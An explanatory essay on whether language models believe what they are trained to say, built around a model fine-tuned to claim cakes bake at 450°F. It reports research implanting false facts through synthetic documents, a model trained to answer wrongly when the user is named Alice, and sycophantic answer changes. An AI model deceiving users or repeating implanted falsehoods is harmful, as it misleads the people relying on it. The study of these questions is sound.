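# Do language models believe what they are trained to say? Learned associations, belief and claims of confirmation bias

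## What is at issue when a trained model is said to believe its answers?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, and training on a great deal of existing text shapes what it produces. People who work with these programs often say that a model knows something, believes it, or won't change its mind. Some researchers mean this literally, some use it as shorthand, and others think it is a plain mistake about what kind of thing a model is. They disagree more sharply when a model keeps giving a false answer after something has contradicted it.

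Cakes usually bake at about 350°F, but in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer 450°F. In their standard method, they further trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on 40,000 computer-written documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents, which included mock textbooks, news stories and academic papers, all treated the chosen falsehood as true. They also tried training on conversations. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reliable sources, and the assistant replies that 450°F is "an established technical protocol" and cites a textbook and two cookery schools.

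A user may then object, a second model may argue the point over several turns, or a web search may turn up a proper recipe. Sometimes the answer stays at 450°F, depending largely on the kind of correction. In one transcript, a Qwen 3 model trained on the same false fact mentions 350°F in its reasoning and describes it as common advice, but still settles on 450°F.

Researchers may say that a trained model has kept a learned output, that it believes a falsehood, or that it shows confirmation bias. They sometimes use all three descriptions for much the same behaviour, but each is a stronger claim than the one before it and needs additional evidence.

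### Two places where a correction can land

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns its input into those probabilities. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. After the words "preheat the oven for the cake to", an ordinary model should assign much of its probability to 350.

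Pretraining first sets the model's weights, θ. It runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts θ slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning does much the same with a smaller, chosen set of examples, and may also use people's judgements of which answers are better. Training on forty thousand documents that say to bake cakes at 450°F moves probability from "350" to "450".

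*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a 2025 philosophical paper, argues that even a model trained to answer questions has learned only which tokens tend to follow which, and doesn't know that its inputs contain questions or that its outputs are answers. The paper's description of training is accurate, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the model believes its answers, because it covers what training rewarded and not what the weights came to contain as a result. Something that deserves to be called belief might develop because it helps predict text, or it might never develop, and finding out requires examining the trained model.

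A correction can reach the model through training or through a conversation. New training data that gives the temperature as 350°F changes the weights, θ, and the change carries over into every later conversation. A user who types "it's 350" changes only the x's, so the next conversation starts with the same weights as before.

The routes also differ in how they treat evidence. A training step raises the probability of the training text, and the procedure itself doesn't check whether that text is trustworthy. The influence of text in the prompt can depend on how reliable its source appears. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions along with a source's endorsement of a wrong answer, and varied the source's claimed track record. The better the claimed record, the more often the models adopted the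 wrong answer.

Putting 450°F in the prompt does not have the same effect as training it into the weights, though someone who read only the final figure would miss the difference. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when the small Qwen model they started from answered in line with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

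"The model kept its answer after correction" can mean that it still answered 450°F after further training or that it still did so after an argument, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The phrase also leaves open what "the model" is. Bryan Wilder, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether the believer would be the base model, the model together with a particular set of instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. Suppose a user persuades the cake model to answer 350°F on Monday, and it answers 450°F to somebody else on Tuesday. The user changed the believer's mind if the believer is the model together with Monday's conversation, but not if it is the set of weights.

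### What each description claims

A model has retained a learned output if it answered 450°F to questions about cake temperature before the correction and still does so afterward. Transcripts are enough to check this. Saying that the output was retained implies nothing about what lies behind the answer, which might be very little. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. They think such a model is probably just producing a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

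People, too, can produce a sentence without believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pupil who reads a line aloud from a worksheet. If she asserted the line, she would be vouching for her own belief in it, but reading it aloud commits her only to the words being on the page. The cake model's "450°F" could be the same kind of recitation, and the fact that the model retains the answer doesn't rule this out.

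Belief requires the figure to do some work elsewhere. If the model takes 450°F to be correct, that should show when it writes code for a smart oven, advises on safety in a commercial bakery, or estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment (hotter ovens wear out sooner). Slocum and colleagues built tests of just this kind. A model with nothing more than a learned association could answer 450°F when someone asks for the temperature and then program the oven for 350°F. A belief should also answer to evidence in some way. Philosophers disagree about what else it needs, and researchers who use the word set the bar at very different heights:

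- Sutradhar and Roger state outright that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it does", and they warn that behaviour can't separate a model that believes a fact from one that has learned to follow it.
- *Layer of Truth* (2025) looks inside the model instead. It defines a "belief shift" as a change in which of two statements, the true or the false one, the model's internal representations favour.
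- *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) goes furthest, and treats the instilled belief as the cause of what the model does on unrelated tasks.

That last study shows why a spread of effects isn't quite enough to show that a model holds a belief. Models trained to believe that they were worthless stated needs of their own less often than models trained to believe that they were worthy, by 12 to 15 percentage points in most of the comparisons, which looks like the effect of a belief. But several other measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with whether the trained belief was positive or negative, regardless of which belief it was. Some of the spread may therefore have come from a general gloominess rather than the content of any one belief. Effects of training on cake temperatures are easier to attribute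 to a specific belief, since it is hard to see how a general mood would lead a model to set an oven to 450.

Confirmation bias adds a fault in how evidence is handled. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review in psychology, describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Psychologists usually look for it in how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. A baker with this bias who believes cakes should bake at 450°F might look up only recipes that use that temperature, blame the tin when a cake burns, and remember the two cakes that came out well.

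A charge of confirmation bias thus assumes that the model already has a belief or hypothesis that it favours when it handles evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) argues that nobody can measure the bias without reliable access to the prior belief. Nickerson's wording does not strictly require a belief, because one can have a hypothesis in hand without believing it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines the bias in terms of belief but tests for it by having models guess a hidden rule about number triples, which a model can do without believing its guess.

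Confirmation bias also has to be a fault. Someone who had read thousands of textbooks and articles, all giving 450°F, wouldn't be biased for doubting one stranger who said 350°F, even though 450°F is wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be true. By the same reasoning, someone can keep a false answer without being biased, or drop it without using good judgement.

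Much published work does not distinguish between these descriptions. *CogBias* (2026) uses "belief perseverance" for cases where a model's learned answer conflicts with the text in its prompt and the learned answer wins, which looks like retention. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes "model beliefs" that are confidently wrong, but suggests that the bias comes from memorisation. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) doubts that models hold beliefs in the human sense and redefines confirmation bias as a tendency to amplify the framing of the user's prompt. If the cake model keeps answering 450°F when a user insists on 350°F, it shows no confirmation bias under this last definition, because it has resisted the user's framing, yet it is a clear case of belief perseverance as *CogBias* uses the term.

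### The user's beliefs are a separate matter

Some research on "belief in language models" tests whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs, not whether they hold beliefs themselves. If a user writes "I believe cakes bake at 350°F. What temperature do I believe is right?", the correct reply is 350°F, whatever temperature the model would give if asked directly.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) studied how well models tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* put 13,000 questions to 24 models. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones but had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that". That group included GPT-4o, so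 the figures describe models that are now old.

A related line of work uses stories in which a character misses an event and so has a false belief about where something is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models respond to what the character believes, but less well than people do, and that small changes to the story can make them fail. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes it as contested whether this amounts to any real grasp of other minds. Either way, the findings concern a skill that a model could excel at without holding any beliefs of its own, and it seems possible that a model could hold beliefs but lack the skill.

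Both questions arise in sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what their users think. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change of answer caused by the user's statement of belief, so agreement alone doesn't count. If the cake model switches to 350°F merely because the user holds that opinion, the switch is sycophantic even though the new answer is right. A model can yield to a correction or resist one without revising or defending a belief.

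### What depends on the choice

Learned association, belief and confirmation bias lead to different predictions. If the cake model has only learned an association, it should answer 450°F to questions that resemble its training, but there is no reason to expect that figure in code it writes for an oven. If it has a belief, the code should use 450°F too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this the test for using the word "belief", which they consider justified if an observer can infer a degree of belief from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the others. Confirmation bias is a general tendency to favour what one already holds, so it should affect true answers as well. A biased model that had never seen the false documents should therefore mishandle evidence against the correct temperature, 350°F, in the same way.

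The remedy also depends on whether the problem is an association, a belief or a bias. More training examples with the right figure may repair an association but leave the oven code wrong. Changing a belief takes evidence, or training broad enough to reach what follows from the belief. If the problem is a bias, supplying the correct temperature fixes one answer but leaves the bias in place.

Work by Shapira and colleagues on sycophancy suggests that a wrong diagnosis can do damage. Developers who see sycophancy purely as approval-seeking will want a model that defers less often. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5, 21% of the time against 78%. But it also followed a credible source much less often, 27% against 98%, and on some questions following the source would have corrected a wrong answer. Instructions telling models not to be sycophantic lowered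 both kinds of adoption.

The choice also determines whether moral words such as "lie" apply. On the definition that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A model that has only learned an association can't meet that condition, and one that believes 450°F is correct is making an honest mistake. Only a model that believes 350°F is correct but outputs 450°F could be lying. Strategic deception would also require the aim of giving somebody a false belief in order to bring something about. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its own earlier statement might be honest both times. They raise this because anyone building a lie detector for AI systems needs correctly labelled examples, and the same "450°F" could be labelled a lie or an honest answer.

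## What separates a belief from a learned association?

Whether the cake model's answers are lies or honest mistakes depends on what it would take for the model to believe something. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a belief is. Some think it is a pattern in what a person does and is ready to do. Others think it is whatever makes the best sense of the person's behaviour, and still others think it is a state inside the person that produces the behaviour. These views lead to different ways of examining the cake model.

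### What a belief might be

In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. People use one map for many journeys, just as one belief affects what they do in situations that have little else in common. Dispositionalists hold that having a belief is nothing more than being disposed to act and react in certain ways. On this view, to believe that cakes bake at 450°F is to be ready to say so, to set ovens accordingly, to be surprised when the cake burns, and so on. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, defends a view of this kind and criticises the popular metaphor of a "Belief Box" in which the mind stores representations.

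A person may fit only part of the pattern. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as though they weren't. He thinks this person is in between believing and not believing in equality, so neither description is quite right.

A dispositionalist would therefore examine the cake model's behaviour in as many situations as possible, from the oven code to whether it warns a baker that a recipe giving 350°F will leave the middle raw. If the results are mixed, they can just describe the mixture, because on this view there is no further fact about what the model really believes.

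Interpretationists start from the position of someone trying to understand a stranger. Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of an entirely unknown language. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, he answered that the interpreter must start by assuming the speaker is right about most things. Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs to a system as long as doing so helps us predict what it will do. Under Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it has them and is rational.

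For the cake model, this means comparing two hypotheses. One is that the model believes the figure and is trying to help. The other is that it has only learned an association, and this hypothesis needs an extra clause for every new setting. If the belief hypothesis keeps working in situations that nobody trained the model for, an interpretationist will say that the model has the belief. How well the hypothesis has to work is less clear. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a generous reading even a chess computer has beliefs.

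Representationalists treat a belief as an internal state. Jerry Fodor held that this state has a content, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", and the causal powers that people ordinarily expect a belief to have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* entry divides those powers into what typically causes or changes a belief, what actions it typically causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. To apply this to the cake model, researchers would have to find the state and alter it. If a single state underlies the direct answer, the oven code and the budget, altering it should change all three.

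These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose training had left the cake model with hundreds of separate habits, such as one for quiz questions, one for oven code and one for budgets, which together covered everything anyone asked. A dispositionalist would have to call that a belief, and an interpretationist probably would too. A representationalist would not, because no single state underlies all the behavior. Training could plausibly produce such a collection, since forty thousand documents in many genres provide a lot of separate practice. Most such collections would fail in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, which is a good reason to test the model on tasks that look nothing like its training.

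### Conditions for a belief inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that with language models it makes sense to look inside, partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. Economists can pay people to report their credences honestly. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, somebody who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, the payment they should expect is

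p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

The last term penalizes announcing anything other than p, so an honest answer earns the most money. A language model can't collect that money, and we don't know whether it would want to.

They also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That view is somewhat outdated now that models write and run programs, and Smolin and Wilder get useful predictions for capable models from behaviour alone. Access to a model's internals is still an advantage. Researchers can read every number a model computes, change any of them, and rerun the same conversation from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

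Researchers usually read those numbers with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations while it processes a sentence and outputs whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a representation found this way should meet to be called belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

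Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The reason given is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. The requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so it allows for individual false beliefs, such as one about cakes. Researchers could first check the probe on settled matters, such as which country a city is in, and then run it on "cakes bake at 450°F". A reading of "true" would then be evidence of a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected the idea for ordinary models because reasonableness is so hard to test. They allow that it might suit a model trained on specially made documents, as the cake model was.

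A probe can separate true statements from false ones by detecting something other than truth, as Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) probes did. Their training data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance.

A coherence test would have caught this. If the cake model gives a high credence to "cakes bake at 450°F", it should give a low one to "cakes do not bake at 450°F", and it should not give "cakes bake at 450°F and Paris is in France" a higher credence than either half. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the measured credence either. But many things other than the model's own beliefs are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of what most Westerners believe. For the cake model, a probe might pick up what the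 training documents imply, which would also pass the test if the documents agree with one another.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's activations should work across subjects. A probe trained on statements about cities and numbers should also work on statements about cakes. If researchers need a separate probe for cakes, they may have found only a feature of sentences about cakes. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for the convenience of the people doing the measuring. They accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them. They also cite Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

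The most important condition for separating a belief from an unused stored fact is use, which requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation. With the cake model, researchers could push "cakes bake at 450°F" towards false and ask for the oven code. A change from 450 to another figure would be evidence of belief. If the code stayed at 450, either the probe had found the wrong representation or the code came from a separate habit.

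Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no condition on how beliefs should change over time, so a model could meet all four of their conditions without ever responding to evidence. Work on human and animal minds that contrasts belief with association gives belief change a much bigger role.

### Drawing the line with association

English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but few can state the rules they are applying. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that the states that store these rules are not beliefs but "subdoxastic" (below the level of belief). People can normally report what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce a new one. Suppose you think that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will conclude that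 he is mistaken if you also believe the rule, but not if your language system merely stores it.

Unlike the English speaker, who uses a rule without being able to state it, the cake model may be able to state its temperature without using it to infer anything else. The model was trained to state that temperature, so its ability to report 450°F is very little evidence of belief. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post that shares Stich's title, describes a similar case, in which a person is disposed to judge that the rule holds but not to infer anything about Chomsky from it.

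Inference is therefore the part of Stich's test worth running. A researcher could tell the cake model that a certain cookbook is unreliable if cakes bake at 450°F, then ask whether to buy it. Advice against buying it would be some evidence of belief, while an answer that ignored the connection would be some evidence of a mere association. But if the model writes "450°F" while working out its answer, it can reason from that text as it could from anything in the prompt, so the test is better if the model has to answer without writing the figure first.

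Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, starts from cases in which people's reactions don't match what they believe. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it would hold, but some still cling to the sides. Gendler says they "alieve" that they are in danger. An alief is a bundle of associations triggered by something in a person's surroundings or thoughts, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Unlike a belief, an alief may not be sensitive to how things really are.

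One of Gendler's examples suggests a good test for language models. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had people watch sugar being poured into two bottles and then label each bottle. People were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. In a later study the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant, because the word "cyanide" affected them even when it was negated. Gendler uses the case to argue that alief doesn't involve accepting anything as true.

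Researchers could run the equivalent experiment by training a fresh copy of the model on thousands of documents denying that cakes bake at 450°F. The denials would still put "cake" and "450" side by side. It would look like association if the copy started answering 450°F, whereas a copy that moved away from 450°F would be responding to what the documents claimed. The comparison with people is limited because aliefs usually include a feeling such as fear or disgust, and nothing in the cake model obviously corresponds to that.

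A model that reasoned its way to 350°F and then programmed the oven for 450°F would resemble the frightened visitor more closely. We couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether the model believes 350°F and merely has a habit of typing 450. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives a reason for caution, arguing that people's verbal states are less sophisticated than philosophers tend to suppose and their non-verbal states more sophisticated, so both meet Stich's and Gendler's standards imperfectly.

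### What argument can change and conditioning can't

If a bell makes you hungry because bells used to come before meals, no argument will stop the hunger. Mandelbaum (2014) bases a test on this observation in *Attitude, Inference, Association*. If evidence or argument can change a state directly, the state isn't an association. He recognises two ways to break an association: extinction, in which the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, and counterconditioning, which pairs the bell with something that has the opposite emotional charge.

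Mandelbaum applies the test to implicit bias, the automatic attitudes towards social groups that people may hold while sincerely disavowing them. In a 2009 experiment by Briñol and colleagues, some students read strong arguments for hiring African American professors, such as smaller classes at no extra cost, and others read weak ones, such as looking trendy. The two texts mentioned African American professors equally often, so any effect of pairing the words should have been the same in both groups. But the students who read the strong arguments had more positive implicit attitudes afterwards. Gawronski and colleagues (2005) found that people who had learned to dislike somebody, and then heard that this person disliked a stranger, tended to like the stranger. Associations alone should have made them dislike the stranger too. Mandelbaum concludes that people were drawing an inference.

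For the cake model, further training on cake recipes that never mention 450°F is the closest equivalent to extinction, and training on recipes that say 350°F is the closest to counterconditioning. If such training changes the model's answer and arguments don't, that would suggest an association. If an argument changes the answer, that would suggest something more, but only with controls like Briñol's, because merely mentioning 350°F in a prompt can make the model more likely to output it. A good argument and a bad one should therefore mention the same temperatures equally often. Researchers could also adapt Gawronski's design by telling the model that a certain author has got every baking temperature wrong and that this author recommends 450°F. Repeating the figure should strengthen an association, whereas a model that follows the reasoning should become less confident in 450°F.

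Mandelbaum thinks that if an argument changes a state, the state is not associative at all. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can (And Can’t) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments*, objects that this confuses "not only" with "not any". If nutritionists discovered that something other than calories affects body weight, it would not follow that calories don't matter. Likewise, if an argument moves the cake model's answer from 450°F to 350°F, something besides association is at work, but association may still contribute a good deal. Byrd seems right, so Mandelbaum's test can at best establish that the model has *more* than a learned association.

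If an argument fails to change a model's answer, the result is harder to interpret. *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (Helton, 2020) argues that people can always revise their beliefs in response to relevant evidence, given their current psychological mechanisms and skills. If they can't revise a state in this way, it is something else, perhaps a supposition or a pretence. The condition concerns ability, so a single failure to revise doesn't show that the state isn't a belief. But if no evidence could shift the cake model from 450°F, then on Helton's view it never believed the figure. That would make it hard to treat extreme stubbornness as extreme confirmation bias, since the model would have no belief to favour. Not everyone would accept Helton's condition. Mandelbaum counts unconscious and unendorsed states as beliefs, and invites readers with stricter standards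 to call them "Structured Thoughts".

All these tests face a difficulty specific to trained models, because the same document can act as both evidence and conditioning. Each of the forty thousand documents states that cakes bake at 450°F, as a textbook does to a student. Each one also puts "cake" near "450", and the training step strengthens the connection, much as repeated pairing does in a pigeon. A correcting document that gives 350°F also does both. If training on such documents changes the answer, the model may have responded to evidence or undergone counterconditioning, and the change looks the same either way.

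Classifying training as assertion or conditioning would not show whether it produces beliefs or associations. Mandelbaum warns against inferring the structure of a state from how somebody acquired it. A single bout of food poisoning can create an association without repetition, and conditioning can teach somebody a connection between whole propositions. The two routes overlap even in people. *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) reports that, in immediate tests, telling people that a group has good or bad attributes shifts their implicit attitudes more than repeatedly showing them the group paired with such attributes. To separate assertion from conditioning in a language model, experimenters have to keep the pairing and change the claim, for instance by using denials, stories labelled as fiction, or a source that the documents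 discredit.

Animal psychologists use another method, changing what the animal wants without changing the facts. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate that food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it less than rats that had learned to avoid a different food. They had never learned that pressing led to anything unpleasant, so the result they expected must have guided them. Adams later found that rats with far more practice kept pressing even after they had learned to avoid the food, which psychologists take as a sign of habit.

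The equivalent for the cake model could be a film crew asking for a cake that is still pale and raw in the middle after the usual half hour. A model that expects 450°F to produce a good cake should suggest a lower temperature, perhaps even 350°F. One that expects a good cake at 350°F should suggest a temperature below that. If the model answers 450°F again, the answer looks like a habit. The model might still hold the belief, since people who know their office has moved sometimes drive to the old one, but the belief wouldn't be producing the answer.

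### Does predicting the next word rule belief out?

Some people think these tests are unnecessary. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, wrote in 2022 that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He was writing about the predictor on its own, so his caution doesn't automatically extend to every system built around one. Others have used the same reasoning as a general argument that language models don't have beliefs.

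Herrmann and Levinstein reply with an analogy from evolution, which selects for leaving descendants. People track the truth about many things because it helps them do that, and a model might likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model has them, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no language model meets their conditions.

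Grzankowski and colleagues examine one version of the argument, that belief is superfluous because next-token prediction already explains everything a model does. They say this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Often such explanations don't compete. Neurons and beliefs explain a person's behaviour at different levels, and few people conclude that beliefs are a myth. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logical task, so calling it prediction doesn't rule out logical reasoning. The prediction explanation assumes less, but it fits any output, so it doesn't help anyone foresee what a model will do next.

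They accept that the debunking argument sometimes works. Models train on many human descriptions of conscious experience, which plausibly explains why they can produce such descriptions, whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, the cake model trained on forty thousand documents giving 450°F, which is enough to explain why it says 450°F when asked. Adding a belief explains nothing more. But this kind of explanation gets much weaker as tasks get further from the training. If the documents never discussed maintenance costs, for example, it doesn't explain why the model expects ovens to wear out sooner.

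The claim "it is only association" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that training worked by strengthening connections between pieces of text. That is true of everything a language model has learned, including whatever lets it do arithmetic, and any belief it had would have to be built the same way. Or it may mean that the cake model has only an isolated link between a type of question and a number. This second reading is a real alternative to belief, and it predicts that the oven code will use 350, that denials will work as well as assertions, and that the quality of an argument won't matter. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about models that pass tests of reasoning about other minds. If such a model is only matching superficial patterns, it should fail when the story changes slightly, but the fact that it predicts tokens is compatible with passing or failing.

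Another version of the argument is that models have the wrong kind of history. Bender and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may well come to represent what people think as it learns to predict what they write, especially if it then gets further training on which answers people prefer. They add that it is very hard to prove that a model isn't doing this, and that cognitive scientists don't know enough to say which histories a mental state requires.

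Sceptics can also point to failures, for example if the cake model says 450°F but then writes 350 in the oven code. One such failure is weak evidence against belief. Grzankowski and colleagues urge care because a system can have a capacity and still fail to show it. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks and don't see its letters. The cake model has presumably seen a lot of ordinary recipes and code containing 350, and an old habit could override a new belief in that one setting. But a long run of failures wherever the figure ought to matter would be very hard to reconcile with belief.

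There is no agreed list of the features a state must have to count as a belief. On some theories, the discomfort people feel at disconfirming evidence is part of what belief is, but most people would think it unfair to deny that a language model has beliefs because it lacks that discomfort. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest settling for a lean kind of belief, which they call "F-belief" after Fodor. A system has an F-belief if it has an internal state with the right content and the right causal role, even if human belief involves more. It is reasonable to call this belief as long as people remember that it is the lean kind. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the cake model has even an F-belief about 450°F.

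Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in their 2025 book *Going Whole Hog*. They start from the observation that language models answer questions, and argue that answering involves knowing and that knowing involves believing. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Cappelen and Dever also argue that the impression of talking to somebody wears off quickly with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but doesn't with a modern model. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a system which keeps up the impression for longer may just be better at creating it. The cake model raises another problem for Cappelen and Dever's argument. Its answer is false, and nobody can know something false, so the argument can't show that the model believes its answer.

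That leaves the preference for the simplest explanation, known in animal psychology as Morgan's canon. It favours the narrow association as long as the association explains the results as well as a belief would. If the cake model also gets the oven code, the cookbook and the film crew's order right, the association needs so many additions that it no longer looks simpler.

### Which entity would hold the belief?

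If a model passed every test for belief, it would still be unclear what holds the belief. It could be the base model or an instance of it (the model together with one conversation). David Chalmers and others also consider the model while it inhabits a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant, which can appear in millions of conversations and which a user can often replace with another. If the cake model says 450°F as the assistant but 350°F when asked to speak as a French pastry chef, the belief might belong to the assistant and not to the weights. Alternatively, the model might believe 450°F and be playing the chef, or believe 350°F and be playing the assistant. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to run the oven, cookbook and film-crew tests on each persona separately.

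Smolin and Wilder show how to measure part of what this question asks about. They let a model reason about a problem, split the run into several continuations, and compare the beliefs they infer from each. These beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it is at least sometimes useful to attribute a belief to an instance of the model and not just to the base model.

A test for belief can give different results for a model's weights and for an instance of the model in a single conversation. Helton requires that a believer be able to revise its beliefs in response to evidence. An instance of the cake model can meet this condition if it switches to 350°F in response to a good argument. The weights can't, because conversations don't change them and a training step doesn't weigh evidence. Someone who accepts Helton's condition could therefore conclude that instances of the cake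 model have beliefs about baking but its weights don't.

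## Do a model's outputs fit together well enough to be explained by beliefs?

A belief should affect a model's answers to more than one question, whether it belongs to the model's weights or to a single conversation. If the cake model answers the same question with "450°F" a thousand times, that is weak evidence of belief, since a card with "450°F" printed on it would be just as consistent.

### A lookup table never contradicts itself

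A lookup table pairs each question with a stored answer. It always gives the same answer to the same question, but few people would say it believes anything. It can't answer a question that isn't in the table. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12.

Researchers look for consistency across related questions. An early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), measured whether a model's answers stayed the same when questions were reworded and whether the model also accepted what those answers implied. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a model that gets a fact right also gets related facts right. Larger models pass consistency checks more often, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty.

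A model's answers can also be consistent with one another without a stable state behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has models play twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks an object and the user tries to guess it. The object the model's internal state favours can change from, say, a violin to a cello, while every yes-or-no answer remains consistent with the earlier ones.

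The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even perfect behaviour wouldn't show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would respond as an intelligent person does, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the processing that produces behaviour, and one could say the same about belief. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

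If Block is right, no test of behaviour can prove that a model believes anything. But the lookup table he imagined would be impossibly large. If one hypothesis about a model correctly predicts its answers to questions about new cases, a lookup table of realistic size is a poor explanation for those answers.

### How choices should relate to a belief

Wilder notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He argues that an observer needs some standard for how beliefs ought to relate to actions, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour.

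Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose such a standard in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model that hands out diagnoses at random could still be called rational on the grounds that it wanted to give each patient exactly the diagnosis it gave. To rule this out, they assume that how good an action is depends only on the action and on whether the patient is really ill. They need no other assumption about the model's preferences.

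Two testable conditions follow. First, the stated probability should reflect all the information about the illness that the model uses to make its choice. If a model reports a 30% risk for every patient in a group but diagnoses the illness mostly in those who turn out to have it, it is using information that the 30% leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

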